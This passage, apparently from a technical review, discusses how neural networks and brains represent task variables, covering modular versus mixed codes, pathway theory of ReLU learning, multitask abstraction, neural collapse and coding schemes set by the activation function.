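| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Parallelism score for s | Can a linear readout solve the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per unit | s | c | 1 | no |
| Rotated | s + c | s − c | 1 | no |
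| Explicitly modular | s if c = 1, otherwise 0 | s if c = −1, otherwise 0 | 0 | yes |
| Implicitly modular | s | s·c | 0 | yes |

The first two codes have the same geometry up to scale, although every unit in the second is mixed. The last two also share a geometry. In the explicitly modular code, each context has its own unit. In the implicitly modular code, both units are active in both contexts, but their activity varies along (1, 1) in one context and along (1, −1) in the other. The terms "explicitly modular" and "implicitly modular" come from *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024). A unit reserved for one context is also mixed, because its response to s depends on c, so mixed selectivity does not rule out modules.

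The usual explanation for mixed selectivity is flexibility. *Make Haste Slowly* cites a 2013 paper by Rigotti and colleagues, *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, for the concept. If units mix K binary variables in every possible way, the patterns can span 2ᴷ − 1 dimensions, and a linear readout can learn any division of the inputs. Ten variables already require 1,023 dimensions. The dimensionality of a modular code grows only linearly with the number of variables, but the code supports fewer other tasks.

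### A ReLU network as a set of linear pathways

*Make Haste Slowly* proposes another origin for mixed selectivity: it can be the fastest thing to learn. The analysis starts from the fact that ReLU is a linear function with a switch,

f(u) = step(u) · u,

where step(u) is 1 for positive u and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network therefore behaves like a gated linear network, in which each input turns some linear pathways on and others off. Copying the switch of every unit always gives an exact match, but a network with hundreds of separate switches is no easier to understand than the original. The theory is useful when many units switch together, so that a few pathways reproduce the whole network throughout training.

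Each pathway learns only from the inputs that turn it on. For pathway p, the relevant correlation matrix is

T(p) = (1/P) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the inputs for which p is on.

If a mode of this matrix has singular value s, and the inputs to the pathway have variance d along it, the single-mode equation for linear networks becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − d·a).

While a is small, it grows as e^(2st/τ), so a larger correlation means faster growth. Pathways that are active for the same inputs share the output error, so they compete in what is called the neural race. The faster pathway removes error that the slower one could have learned from, and the slower one may never develop.

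### The switch point in the XOR task

The first test case is the lifted square from the earlier sections, with its height now written as Δ. The + inputs are (1, 1, Δ) and (−1, −1, Δ), and the − inputs are (1, −1, −Δ) and (−1, 1, −Δ). For any Δ above zero, the third coordinate separates the labels with a margin of 2Δ.

There are two natural sets of pathways. The linear solution uses one pathway for both + inputs and another for both − inputs. The correlation for the + pathway is

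(1/4)[(1, 1, Δ) + (−1, −1, Δ)] = (0, 0, Δ/2),

which has length Δ/2. The XOR solution uses four pathways, each on for a single input. The first of these has the correlation (1/4)(1, 1, Δ), with length √(2 + Δ²)/4. By symmetry, the other pathways in each set have the same lengths. The two solutions learn equally fast when

Δ/2 = √(2 + Δ²)/4, so 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², and Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

The XOR pathways learn faster when Δ is below this value, and the linear pathways learn faster when it is above. In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned about as fast as the faster gated network at every Δ, and its loss curve closely followed that network's. The ReLU network therefore learns a nonlinear boundary when Δ is between 0 and 0.816, even though a linear one would separate the classes.

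| Δ | Linear pathways | XOR pathways | Angle between inputs with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | 180° |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 141° |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 120° |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 109° |

The last column shows the geometric meaning of the switch point. A shared pathway learns from the sum of its two inputs, while a separate pathway learns from only one. The sum of two vectors of equal length has that same length exactly when they are 120° apart. The shared pathway is faster at smaller angles, but at larger ones the inputs cancel enough that the separate pathways are faster. The value √(2/3) is therefore specific to this task. For orthogonal inputs, which are 90° apart, the shared units learn faster by a factor of √2, as in the theory of early alignment.

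The two solutions produce different hidden layers. With the XOR pathways, each input activates its own group of units, so the four patterns are equidistant and the target alignment is 0.577. With the linear pathways, inputs with the same label produce the same pattern, and the target alignment is 1. The theory therefore predicts a jump in target alignment at Δ = 0.816, but Alleman and colleagues found that it rose gradually in ReLU networks as they made the label more separable.

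The starting weights can probably explain much of this difference. In the simulations in *Make Haste Slowly*, they had a standard deviation of about 0.00002, so a pathway's initial strength was roughly 10⁻⁸. If two pathways both start at strength a₀, the slower one has reached a strength of about a₀^(1 − slower speed / faster speed) by the time the faster one reaches about 1.

| Starting strength | Slower pathway at Δ = 0.5 | Slower pathway at Δ = 1 |
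|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻² | 0.22 | 0.54 |

When training starts from tiny weights, the losing pathways stay negligible except near the switch point. With larger initial weights, the hidden layer ends up with both kinds of unit, in proportions that change smoothly with Δ. The noise and the different loss in the experiments of Alleman and colleagues may also contribute. Training on their task from much smaller weights would directly test the explanation based on initial weight size.

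### Units shared by all but one context

The second task in *Make Haste Slowly* resembles the semantic tasks used for linear networks, with context added. The input is a one-hot code for the item and another for the context, and every item appears in every context. The network must output the item's properties. One block of properties applies in all contexts and forms a hierarchy. Each remaining block applies in only one context and must be zero in the others. This last requirement makes the task nonlinear, because whether a property applies depends on the combination of item and context.

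With three contexts, the trained ReLU network behaved like four pathways. One was always on and learned the part of the output that a linear function of item and context can produce. Each of the other three was on in two contexts and off in the third. The solution was not modular, since no units were specific to a single context. The gated network with these pathways closely matched the ReLU network's loss, outputs and relative positions of hidden patterns throughout training.

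It may seem odd that pathways shared between contexts can produce outputs specific to one. They do it by cancelling each other's errors. Take a property from each of the three context-specific blocks, and suppose a given item exceeds the average item by 1 on each of them when the right context is present. In context 1, this part of the output should be (1, 0, 0). The pathways contribute:

- always on: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
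- off in context 2: (1/3, −2/3, 1/3)
- off in context 3: (1/3, 1/3, −2/3)

The contributions of the three active pathways sum to (1, 0, 0). None of them gives the right answer by itself, and removing any one would leave errors in all three blocks. The pathway that is off in context 1 would have contributed (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3).

With four and five contexts, the ReLU network again matched one shared pathway and C further pathways, each on in C − 1 of the C contexts. Any two contexts have C − 2 of these further pathways in common, out of the C − 1 that are on in each, so the shared fraction rises from half with three contexts to three quarters with five. In a network with a separate module for each context, two contexts would have none in common.

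### How strong is the uniqueness result?

*Make Haste Slowly* argues that only one set of pathways fits the training curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. If another set also fit, the absence of context-specific units would be only one possible interpretation.

With two items and two contexts, a single ReLU unit cannot be on for item 2 in context 1 and item 1 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations. Let its weights be a and b from items 1 and 2, and c and d from contexts 1 and 2. The unit would need b + c > 0 and a + d > 0 to be on for the first two combinations, and a + c ≤ 0 and b + d ≤ 0 to be off for the others. Adding the inequalities in each pair gives a + b + c + d > 0 and a + b + c + d ≤ 0, which contradict each other.

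The inequalities do not quite establish the proof's conclusion that a useful unit either switches by context or responds to a single combination of item and context. For example, a unit with a = c = 1 and b = d = −0.5 has summed inputs of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it is on for three combinations and off for the fourth. The proof does not discuss or exclude such units, though the close match between the networks suggests that they contribute little in this task.

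Removing an input feature or an output from a pathway can never increase its largest singular value, so a pathway that uses all of them learns at least as fast as one that leaves some out. Because all inputs and targets are non-negative, adding examples also speeds up the always-on pathway, making it the fastest available. By a similar argument, pathways reserved for single examples are slower.

The remaining pathways are active in either one context or two, and for these cases the proof relies on simulation. The networks with two-context pathways learned faster and matched the ReLU network. When all six kinds of contextual pathway trained together, the one-context pathways stayed inactive.

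This step does not follow from the speeds alone. Once the always-on pathway has finished learning, the remaining errors for each item sum to zero across contexts. The error summed over contexts 2 and 3 is therefore the negative of the error in context 1, so a pathway that is on in contexts 2 and 3 has the same singular values as one on only in context 1. The advantage probably arises earlier, while the always-on pathway is still learning, because a unit that is on in more contexts then receives more of the shared signal.

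The exact solution also assumes that the input and input-output correlation matrices share singular vectors, and that the weights align with these vectors early in training. The alignment assumption fails in networks with two hidden layers. In those networks, the first hidden layer was active for every input and acted as a linear layer. The second hidden layer could in principle have responded to specific combinations of item and context, but it again developed one shared pathway and others that were active in two of three contexts.

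The shared pathway aligned at around epoch 500 and the contextual pathways only at around epoch 12,000, but the timing varied between runs. The comparison therefore used 100 runs of each network and matched a typical run of one to a typical run of the other. The plateaus and the outputs at each plateau agreed, but this is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, where one predicted curve fitted the network throughout.

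Finding the pathways in larger networks is difficult. *Make Haste Slowly* offers a simple method that records which inputs activate each unit at many points in training, over several runs, and clusters these on-off patterns. With four clusters, the method recovered the pathways in the three-context task. With fewer clusters, some blended two patterns and showed units as partly on.

### Many tasks based on a few variables

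The pathways in the context task are reusable but not strictly abstract, because units still mix item and context. Other studies find that training on several tasks makes hidden layers more abstract. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023), feedforward networks learned many classifications of the same stimuli, by supervised or reinforcement learning, and developed abstract representations of the variables underlying the stimuli.

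This follows from the geometry of the targets. Suppose the stimuli are the corners of a square, and each task splits the square with a random line through its centre. Two corners separated by an angle θ receive the same label with probability 1 − θ/π. With labels of ±1, their similarity in the targets, averaged over many tasks, is 1 − 2θ/π. This is 0 for neighbouring corners and −1 for opposite corners, the same as in the original square. With enough tasks, the target geometry is therefore a copy of the square, and both of its variables have a parallelism score of 1. For the corners of a cube, the copy is less exact, and the same calculation gives a score of 0.70.

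Abstraction increases with the number of tasks only if the tasks depend in a simple way on a few shared variables. Many arbitrary labels, like those in the random tasks of Alleman and colleagues, instead make the targets nearly equidistant.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a related result for networks that accumulate noisy evidence. In each trial, the network receives noisy, nonlinearly transformed observations of a hidden point x* in D dimensions and has to report which side of each of several boundaries the point lies on. For each boundary, an optimal network outputs a probability that depends on how far the best estimate of x* lies from that boundary, so the distances can be calculated from the outputs. With at least D boundaries in sufficiently different directions, the distances determine the estimate.

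For instance, suppose two tasks are to decide whether x₁ and x₂ are positive, and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2. Outputs of 0.84 and 0.31 then place x₁ 1 standard deviation above zero and x₂ 0.5 standard deviations below it, so the estimate is (0.2, −0.1). Without noise, the outputs would be 1 and 0, which give only the signs. Noise is necessary for the guarantee because it makes the outputs graded. If the output function is sigmoid-shaped, the estimate is also approximately a linear function of the hidden activity.

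A code can be linearly decodable without being abstract, so Vafidis and colleagues also tested how well a linear readout generalises. In recurrent ReLU networks with D = 2, they trained a linear decoder on three quadrants of the hidden space of x* and tested it on the fourth. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% for a decoder trained on all four (medians over five networks).

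The generalisation gap shrank as the number of tasks grew. In the theory, the directions for different variables are guaranteed to become orthogonal only when tasks far outnumber dimensions, but in the experiments they became orthogonal in transformers with about as many tasks as dimensions.

These results also show that ReLU units do not prevent abstraction. In the networks of Vafidis and colleagues, individual ReLU units had sparse, mixed responses, yet the layer as a whole encoded the variables along consistent directions. In the ReLU networks trained on the four-cluster task, by contrast, nothing in the labels favored representing the clusters as combinations of two variables.

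Is an abstract code also the best one for learning further tasks? Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, calculate how well a simple linear readout generalises, on average, over all tasks that split the hidden variables with a flat boundary. The readout adds up the training patterns, weighted by their labels. Under certain conditions, its error depends on four quantities and falls as any of them rises:

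- the total correlation between the units and the hidden variables
- how orthogonal the coding directions of different variables are, and how evenly they share the variance
- how little noise lies along the coding directions
- the participation ratio of the activity

With few training examples, all four matter. The contributions of the first and last vanish as the number of examples grows, but poor separation of the variables from each other or from the noise causes errors that no amount of data removes. The optimal code always represents independent variables along orthogonal directions. It compresses variables that rarely affect the labels when there are few examples and expands them when there are many.

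This theory describes which code would be best but doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds it. Wakhloo and colleagues trained a multilayer network on 500 random tasks whose inputs had first passed through another, random network. The readout's error on new tasks rose through the random network and fell sharply through the layers of the trained one, so training at least improved the geometry.

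These results all assume that the correct answer is a simple function of the hidden variables, regardless of context. If the rule changes with context, a fully abstract code fails, as in the first two rows of the table of codes. The network then has to combine context with the other variables, and the results differ on how it does this.

### When each context gets its own units

Johnston and Fusi trained feedforward networks on context-dependent tasks, varying the geometry of the inputs and the number of tasks per context. Their standard setup had three variables relevant to the decision, four irrelevant variables and two contexts. The input geometry ranged from one dimension for each variable to one dimension for each combination of values. Every task was linear within a context, but a single linear boundary usually could not fit the rules for both contexts.

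The learned representation depended mainly on the input geometry. Networks with low-dimensional inputs developed explicit modules, with separate groups of units for the two contexts. In one example, these modules formed with only one task per context. High-dimensional inputs led to unstructured or implicitly modular codes, depending on the number of tasks. Johnston and Fusi detected modules by clustering the units according to their average activity in each context. They found no modules in the inputs using the same test, so training had created them.

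Modular networks also learned a new context faster than unstructured networks when it was related to an old one, but more slowly when it was unrelated. Networks generalised better to unseen stimuli when their inputs were lower-dimensional, and the number of tasks made little difference. Learning a new task within a familiar context instead depended on the number of tasks, with little effect of input dimensionality. The later *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the main claim beyond context to complex behaviour in general, and again finds modules only when the input is low-dimensional.

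*Make Haste Slowly*, by contrast, found no context-specific units, but it tested three, four and five contexts, while the standard setup of Johnston and Fusi has two. If each contextual pathway is on in all but one context, then with two contexts it is on in exactly one. The two results may therefore agree for two contexts, apart from the always-on pathway. *Make Haste Slowly* also uses one-hot inputs, which are high-dimensional because they are all equidistant, and the findings of Johnston and Fusi imply that this alone would favour less modular codes. Training on low-dimensional inputs with three or more contexts would separate the two explanations. If the number of contexts explains the difference, the units should again be shared by all contexts but one.

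How similar the tasks are also affects how much their representations overlap. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five decision tasks at once. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces of the hidden activity. The fifth, which required working memory because it presented its options one after another, occupied a nearly orthogonal subspace.

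Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained networks on context-dependent decisions and found that the variance of the initial weights determined the geometry of the learned representations. Lazy networks expanded the inputs into a high-dimensional code that was much the same for any task. Rich networks emphasised the features relevant in each context. In deep convolutional networks, rich training produced a grid-like arrangement in the early layers, orthogonal codes for the contexts in the middle layers and parallel codes in the deepest layers. A single network can therefore look modular or abstract depending on the layer.

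The nonlinearity most clearly affects whether modules appear as groups of units. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, recurrent networks reused the same patterns of activity in different tasks. For example, several tasks that required remembering an angle shared one circular memory. When the units' activity could only be positive, separate clusters of units carried these patterns, and disabling a cluster impaired specific functions. The modules corresponded to computations rather than to tasks, so a task could use several modules and share them with other tasks.

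Non-negative activity limits how freely a code can rotate, because rotating a set of non-negative patterns usually makes some values negative, which ReLU units cannot output. According to *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024), whether it is then better for units to separate or mix variables depends on how widely the variables' joint values spread in the data, not on whether the variables are statistically independent. Two variables can be correlated and still get separate units if their extreme values occur together in enough combinations. The paper uses this to explain why some recordings from the entorhinal cortex show separate codes for space and reward and others show mixed ones.

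### A test in the human prefrontal cortex

Brain recordings can test whether geometry follows task structure outside artificial networks. In *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations*, Bhandari, Keglovits and colleagues (2025) used functional MRI to record brain activity while people performed two categorisation tasks. Each stimulus combined a sound with two visual features. In the flat task, participants had to learn which combinations belonged to each response category. In the hierarchical task, the sound set a context that determined which visual feature mattered. The same people performed both tasks, so individual differences cannot explain differences between the geometries.

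The lateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for flexible behaviour, represented the tasks differently. In the flat task, one axis encoded the response category abstractly, while the stimuli within each category kept a high-dimensional arrangement. In the hierarchical task, the main axis encoded the context. Within each context, a low-dimensional geometry compressed the irrelevant feature and encoded the relevant one abstractly. Properties of the neural patterns also correlated with reaction times and choices. The primary auditory cortex, the control region, did not adapt to the task in the same way.

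The eLife reviewers called the evidence solid but raised several objections, to which Bhandari and colleagues gave a provisional reply:

- **Difficulty.** People made more errors in the flat task, which could have affected the comparison. The analyses used only correct trials and had already accounted for response times. The flat task also provided slightly less data, on average 21.7 scanning runs per person against 23.8, but equalising the number of runs did not meaningfully change the results. The reply promised to add performance as a covariate.
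- **Control regions.** One reviewer found a single auditory region too little for a task with two visual features. Preliminary results from the early visual cortex showed a similar pattern to the auditory cortex, although the visual cortex also encoded the context in the hierarchical task.
- **Null results.** In places, the paper treated the absence of a significant difference as evidence that there was none. The reply agreed to correct this.

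The most important objection came from a reviewer, who argued that the flat task amounts to memorisation and therefore always needs a higher-dimensional representation. Bhandari and colleagues answer that a small feedforward network can solve it perfectly with two hidden units, one for each response category, so the task does not require the high-dimensional arrangement within categories. They also point out that a lazy network would represent both tasks in high dimensions, so a difference in dimensionality between the tasks is evidence against purely lazy learning in this region.

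The reply answers the strong version of the objection but not a weaker one. The existence of a two-unit solution does not show that training would normally find it. The ReLU layers in the four-cluster task also had a strong label axis and kept the inputs within each class apart, although the labels did not require it. A rich network could produce a similar difference between the two tasks without any special principle of prefrontal coding. The neural network simulations promised for the revision would be more informative if they included the geometry of wider trained networks as well as that of the smallest network that works.

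The scans also do not show which kind of context code the prefrontal cortex uses, because each measurement point in functional MRI averages the activity of a very large number of neurons. The low-dimensional, context-specific geometry that Bhandari and colleagues found could come from separate but intermingled groups of neurons for each context, or from shared neurons with orthogonal patterns. Telling these apart requires recordings from individual neurons.

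## The same geometry carried by different neurons

A kernel matrix cannot show which neurons carry a geometry, even when it is computed from a recording of every neuron in the layer, because each entry is a sum over all of them.

Two layers of 100 units can distinguish class A from class B using different numbers of active units. In one, a single unit outputs 7.07 for class A, another outputs 7.07 for class B, and the other 98 always output 0. In the other, 50 units output 1 for class A and the other 50 output 1 for class B. In both layers, two inputs from the same class have an inner product of 50 (7.07² ≈ 50 and 50 · 1² = 50), and two inputs from different classes have an inner product of 0. If the two active units in the first layer output 1 instead of 7.07, the kernel matrix shrinks by a factor of 50 but keeps its form.

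Kernel alignment, participation ratio and parallelism score depend only on inner products between patterns, so they are the same for both layers. Deleting one active unit has different effects, erasing a whole class from the first layer but weakening the signal for one class by only 2% in the second.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, use a two-class comparison of this kind to separate geometry from what they call the coding scheme. A unit's code is the subset of classes that activate it, and the coding scheme is the collection of codes across the layer. Their theory predicts which scheme a trained network will have, depending on its activation function. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature Communications* (2025) reports the same three outcomes for linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks.

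### Sampling the solutions

The theory describes typical solutions, not the path that training takes to reach them. For one output, the network computes

ŷ = (1/N) Σⱼ vⱼ f(uⱼ)

where uⱼ is the summed input of hidden unit j and vⱼ its readout weight. With several classes there is one output per class, and vⱼ becomes a list of weights.

The factor 1/N puts the network in the rich regime. If the readout weights and hidden activities were unrelated, the N terms in the output sum would largely cancel, leaving a sum of order √N and an output of order 1/√N. To produce an output of order 1, the hidden activity must be correlated with the readout weights. With a factor of 1/√N, random features would give an output of order 1, and the network would be in the lazy regime.

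Van Meegen and Sompolinsky then assign a probability to each setting of the weights. This Bayesian posterior is the product of a factor that falls as the squared error on the training data rises and a Gaussian prior that falls as the weights grow. A temperature sets the balance between them. Near zero temperature, only weights that fit the training data remain, and their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Sampling from this distribution resembles training for a very long time with weight decay and added noise.

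The prior is unusual in that the allowed variance of the readout weights shrinks as the number of training inputs P grows. With one hidden layer, this variance is 1/P. Without this scaling, the readout weights would grow with P and undo the effect of the 1/N factor.

### Three distributions of readout weights

When the width, the input dimension and the number of training inputs are all large, the units of the last hidden layer become statistically independent. Each unit's responses to the training inputs depend on its own readout weights, so the distribution of these weights across the layer determines the coding scheme.

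In a linear network, this distribution is Gaussian. A unit's average response follows the training targets, with a strength proportional to its readout weights. Because these weights vary continuously, every unit responds to every class by a different amount, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky call an analog code. Individual units have no special role in a linear network, because rotating the hidden layer and the readout weights together leaves the output and the Gaussian prior unchanged.

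For orthonormal inputs and one hidden layer, the formula for the average kernel matrix simplifies to

K = I + √P · L^½

where L is the target kernel matrix. The learned part is again the square root of the target kernel, as after gradient descent from small weights. The identity matrix I is a remnant of the input layout, which the random weights of the prior keep in place.

In a sigmoidal network, where f runs from 0 to 1, only a few combinations of readout weights occur. A large group of units shares each combination, and all the units in a group have the same code, which makes the network's code redundant.

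ReLU networks have a sparse code, in which a handful of outlier units carry the class information. Almost all units belong to a bulk with identical, modest readout weights and therefore a single shared code, which is not enough to separate the classes. The outliers have activities and readout weights of order √N. In a layer of 500 units, √500 is about 22, so one outlier alone can contribute 22 · 22 / 500 ≈ 1 to the output.

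A rough calculation helps explain why many sigmoidal units contribute to the output. Suppose the layer has to produce an output of 1, and the readout divides the weighted sum of activities by N. If N sigmoidal units each have an activity of 1, each needs a readout weight of 1, and the squared weights add up to N. A single unit with the same activity would need a weight of N, whose square is N². The prior favours small weights, so it strongly favours using many units.

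A ReLU unit can raise its activity instead. Replacing one ReLU unit with k copies, each with all its weights divided by √k, changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights. The preference for small weights therefore favors neither a few strong ReLU units nor many weak copies of them. The outcome must depend on how many weight settings of each kind fit the data, because the theory samples from all of them.

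Boursier and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks trained from very small initial weights, the active units collapse onto only two directions. Unlike in the sparse code, many units can be active.

### Permutation symmetry breaking

If two hidden units in the same layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, and the new weights are as probable as the old ones. Across all possible solutions, this permutation symmetry makes every unit in the layer equally likely to represent a given class.

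Each trained network still ends up with one arrangement. If three of 500 ReLU units each represent one of three classes, there are 500 · 499 · 498, or about 124 million, ways to assign the classes to units. Moving from one arrangement to another would require passing through extremely improbable weights, so in practice the network keeps the arrangement it has. The symmetry is broken because each solution gives units different roles, even though the rules are the same for all units.

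In Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's samples of linear networks, each unit's readout weights ranged over the whole Gaussian distribution as sampling went on. In their samples of sigmoidal and ReLU networks, each unit's readout weights and code stayed fixed, although the activity of sigmoidal units kept fluctuating around its average.

Sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers are an exception, because units in their first hidden layer changed codes during sampling, while the code in the last hidden layer stayed fixed. Once the units were reordered, the first layer looked the same at the end of sampling as at the beginning. Many labels assigned to those units early on would therefore have been wrong later, even though the layer's coding scheme had not changed. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, the outliers kept their roles in both layers.

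### Three classes and a changing target

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested the theory on a task with no useful structure in the inputs. The training inputs were orthogonal to each other and randomly assigned to three classes, with half in the first class and a quarter in each of the others. The network had to output 1 for an input's own class and an off-target value for the other two.

With 500 inputs, 500 sigmoidal units and an off-target value of 0.5, the layer used four codes: 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 and 1-1-1, where each digit is 1 if the corresponding class activates the unit and 0 if it doesn't. Only a small fraction of units had the code 1-1-1, as the theory also predicted. The theory allows solutions with only three codes, but they are less probable, so the typical network uses more codes than it needs to solve the task.

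Lowering the off-target value changed the scheme:

| Off-target value | Codes for one class | Codes for two classes | Code for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 | none |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 | none |
| 0.4 | none | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 | none |
| 0.5 | none | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 | 1-1-1 |

The centred geometry of the targets does not explain these changes. The three target patterns form an equilateral triangle at every off-target value in the table, and raising the value only makes the triangle smaller. The part that all targets have in common also changes. The network has no output offset, so its hidden units have to supply this common part, which is probably why units that respond to several classes replace units that respond to one.

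Noise can remove the code. With an off-target value of 0.5, some units had a code at a temperature of 0.07, but none was visible at 0.08.

The ReLU network had three outlier units, each active for a single class, with a positive readout weight for that class and negative weights for the others. The activity of the other 497 units was largely unrelated to the task. A network with two hidden layers also had three outliers in each layer, but the rest of the second layer had a weak code as well.

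The linear example used two hidden layers of 200 units. The analog code was clear in the second layer and hardly visible in the first, where the theory scales the learned part of the kernel matrix by 1/√P, or about 0.07.

These three-class examples do not fully isolate the effect of the activation function, because the off-target value also differed. It was 0 for the linear network, 0.5 for the main sigmoidal one and −0.5 for the ReLU network. A two-class example is a cleaner comparison because all three kinds of network had one hidden layer and the same targets of 1 and −1. Their kernel matrices looked similar, but their units had the three different kinds of code.

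### From digits to photographs

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with layers of 100 units on 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. The linear network again had an analog code, the sigmoidal network had a redundant one, and the ReLU network had three outliers, one per digit. The codes also appeared on test images the networks had not seen, though some difficult images disrupted the redundant code.

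The sigmoidal network did much worse on photographs. Trained on 100 greyscale images from three classes of CIFAR-10, it developed the same redundant code on the training images as it had for digits. On test images the code disappeared, and the network classified almost at random. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 sigmoidal units, trained on all 50,000 images and all ten classes, reached a test accuracy of 0.45, and its codes carried over to test images to varying degrees. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky report CIFAR-10 results only for sigmoidal networks.

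A unit that responds to all the cats in the training set may therefore encode only which training images are labelled "cat". Even where codes carried over, they contributed little to the networks' performance. In the linear case, the average prediction is exactly that of a network with random features. In the nonlinear cases, it was not much better, and most of the improvement came from smaller variation between sampled networks.

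### Weight decay and noise

To explain why earlier work did not report such distinct codes, Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point to two differences from normal training, the noise and a prior that depends on the size of the dataset. They conclude that the prior is the crucial difference. With 500 training inputs and one hidden layer, it penalises a squared readout weight 500 times as heavily as a squared input weight. To their knowledge, weight decay that depends on dataset size is not common in practice.

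Noise matters less for sigmoidal networks than for ReLU networks. Without noise, gradient descent in sigmoidal networks still reached the same redundant code, apart from a few deviating units in some runs, while ReLU networks reached a less sparse code in every run. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suspect that local minima are the cause. Another possible reason is that weight decay penalizes one strong unit and many weak copies equally, so it doesn't by itself make the code sparser.

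In both kinds of network, codes began to appear once the error was near zero, and the weight penalty then sharpened them. Ordinary training may therefore produce weaker versions of the same codes. The prediction that each class has exactly one strong ReLU unit is more doubtful outside the theory's conditions.

### Neural collapse

Standard image classifiers do develop a closely related geometry. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training set. They trained 480 models with different learning rates and analysed the best one for each combination of three architectures and seven datasets, all with equal numbers of images per class. In the last hidden layer, four changes took place together:

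1. The patterns for the training images of each class converged on their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(C − 1).
3. The readout weights for each class came to point along its class mean.
4. The network's decision became the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

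The arrangement in the second step is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. It is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, the angle between any two class means is about 96°. For targets with one output per class, complete collapse gives a target alignment of 1.

The sigmoidal and ReLU networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky come close to this. The average activities for the classes form the same kind of frame, but individual responses vary around these averages, so the first of the four properties does not strictly hold.

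The symmetry depends on equal class sizes. In the linear theory, with orthogonal inputs, one hidden layer and targets of 1 and 0, the learned part of a class's pattern has a squared length of 1/√p, where p is the fraction of inputs in that class, so larger classes have shorter patterns. For three classes with fractions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the squared lengths are 1.41, 2 and 2. The squared distances between classes are then 3.41, 3.41 and 4, so the triangle is no longer equilateral.

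Researchers disagree about how much collapse helps on new data. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several other settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks. Collapse may therefore not have caused the improvement that Papyan and colleagues observed. Collapse is also not automatic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that later work ties it to overparameterisation, the loss function and the dynamics of optimisation.

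### A shape up to rotation, a code up to permutation

Neural collapse describes the distances and angles between class means, which stay the same when a layer's activations are rotated or reflected. A coding scheme specifies which classes activate each unit, so only reordering the units preserves it. Every reordering is a rotation or a reflection, but most rotations mix the units' activations and change the coding scheme.

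Three units and three classes are enough to show the difference. Each unit responds to one class in layer A and to two classes in layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Class 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Class 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The distance between any two classes is √2 in both layers, so the centred kernel matrices are identical. Reordering the units of A cannot produce B, but after centring, B is A with its signs flipped and its units reordered. A general rotation would give each unit a different response to each of the three classes, like the analog code of a linear network.

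ReLU units allow fewer possibilities because they cannot output negative values. If the patterns for different classes are perpendicular before centring, no unit can respond to two classes, because it would add a positive amount to their inner product that no other unit could cancel. Requiring perpendicular patterns rules out layer B, whose uncentred inner products are 1, but does not determine how many units respond to each class.

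### Activation functions with preferred directions

An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks the rotation symmetry of a linear network, because it treats the axes of activity space differently from other directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether this alone makes representations cluster around particular directions.

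Bird compared standard Tanh with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Standard Tanh and isotropic Tanh agree along each axis. For example, both map (1.41, 0) to (0.89, 0). But for (1, 1), a point of the same length on the diagonal, standard Tanh gives (0.76, 0.76), with length 1.08, while isotropic Tanh gives (0.63, 0.63), with length 0.89.

The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and they were trained on CIFAR images. Bird chose reconstruction over classification because class labels with one output per class also have preferred directions and could produce clusters on their own. The compressed layer had 18 units and no activation function before it, so clipping could not have caused any clusters there directly. Later layers could influence the compressed layer only through the gradients during training.

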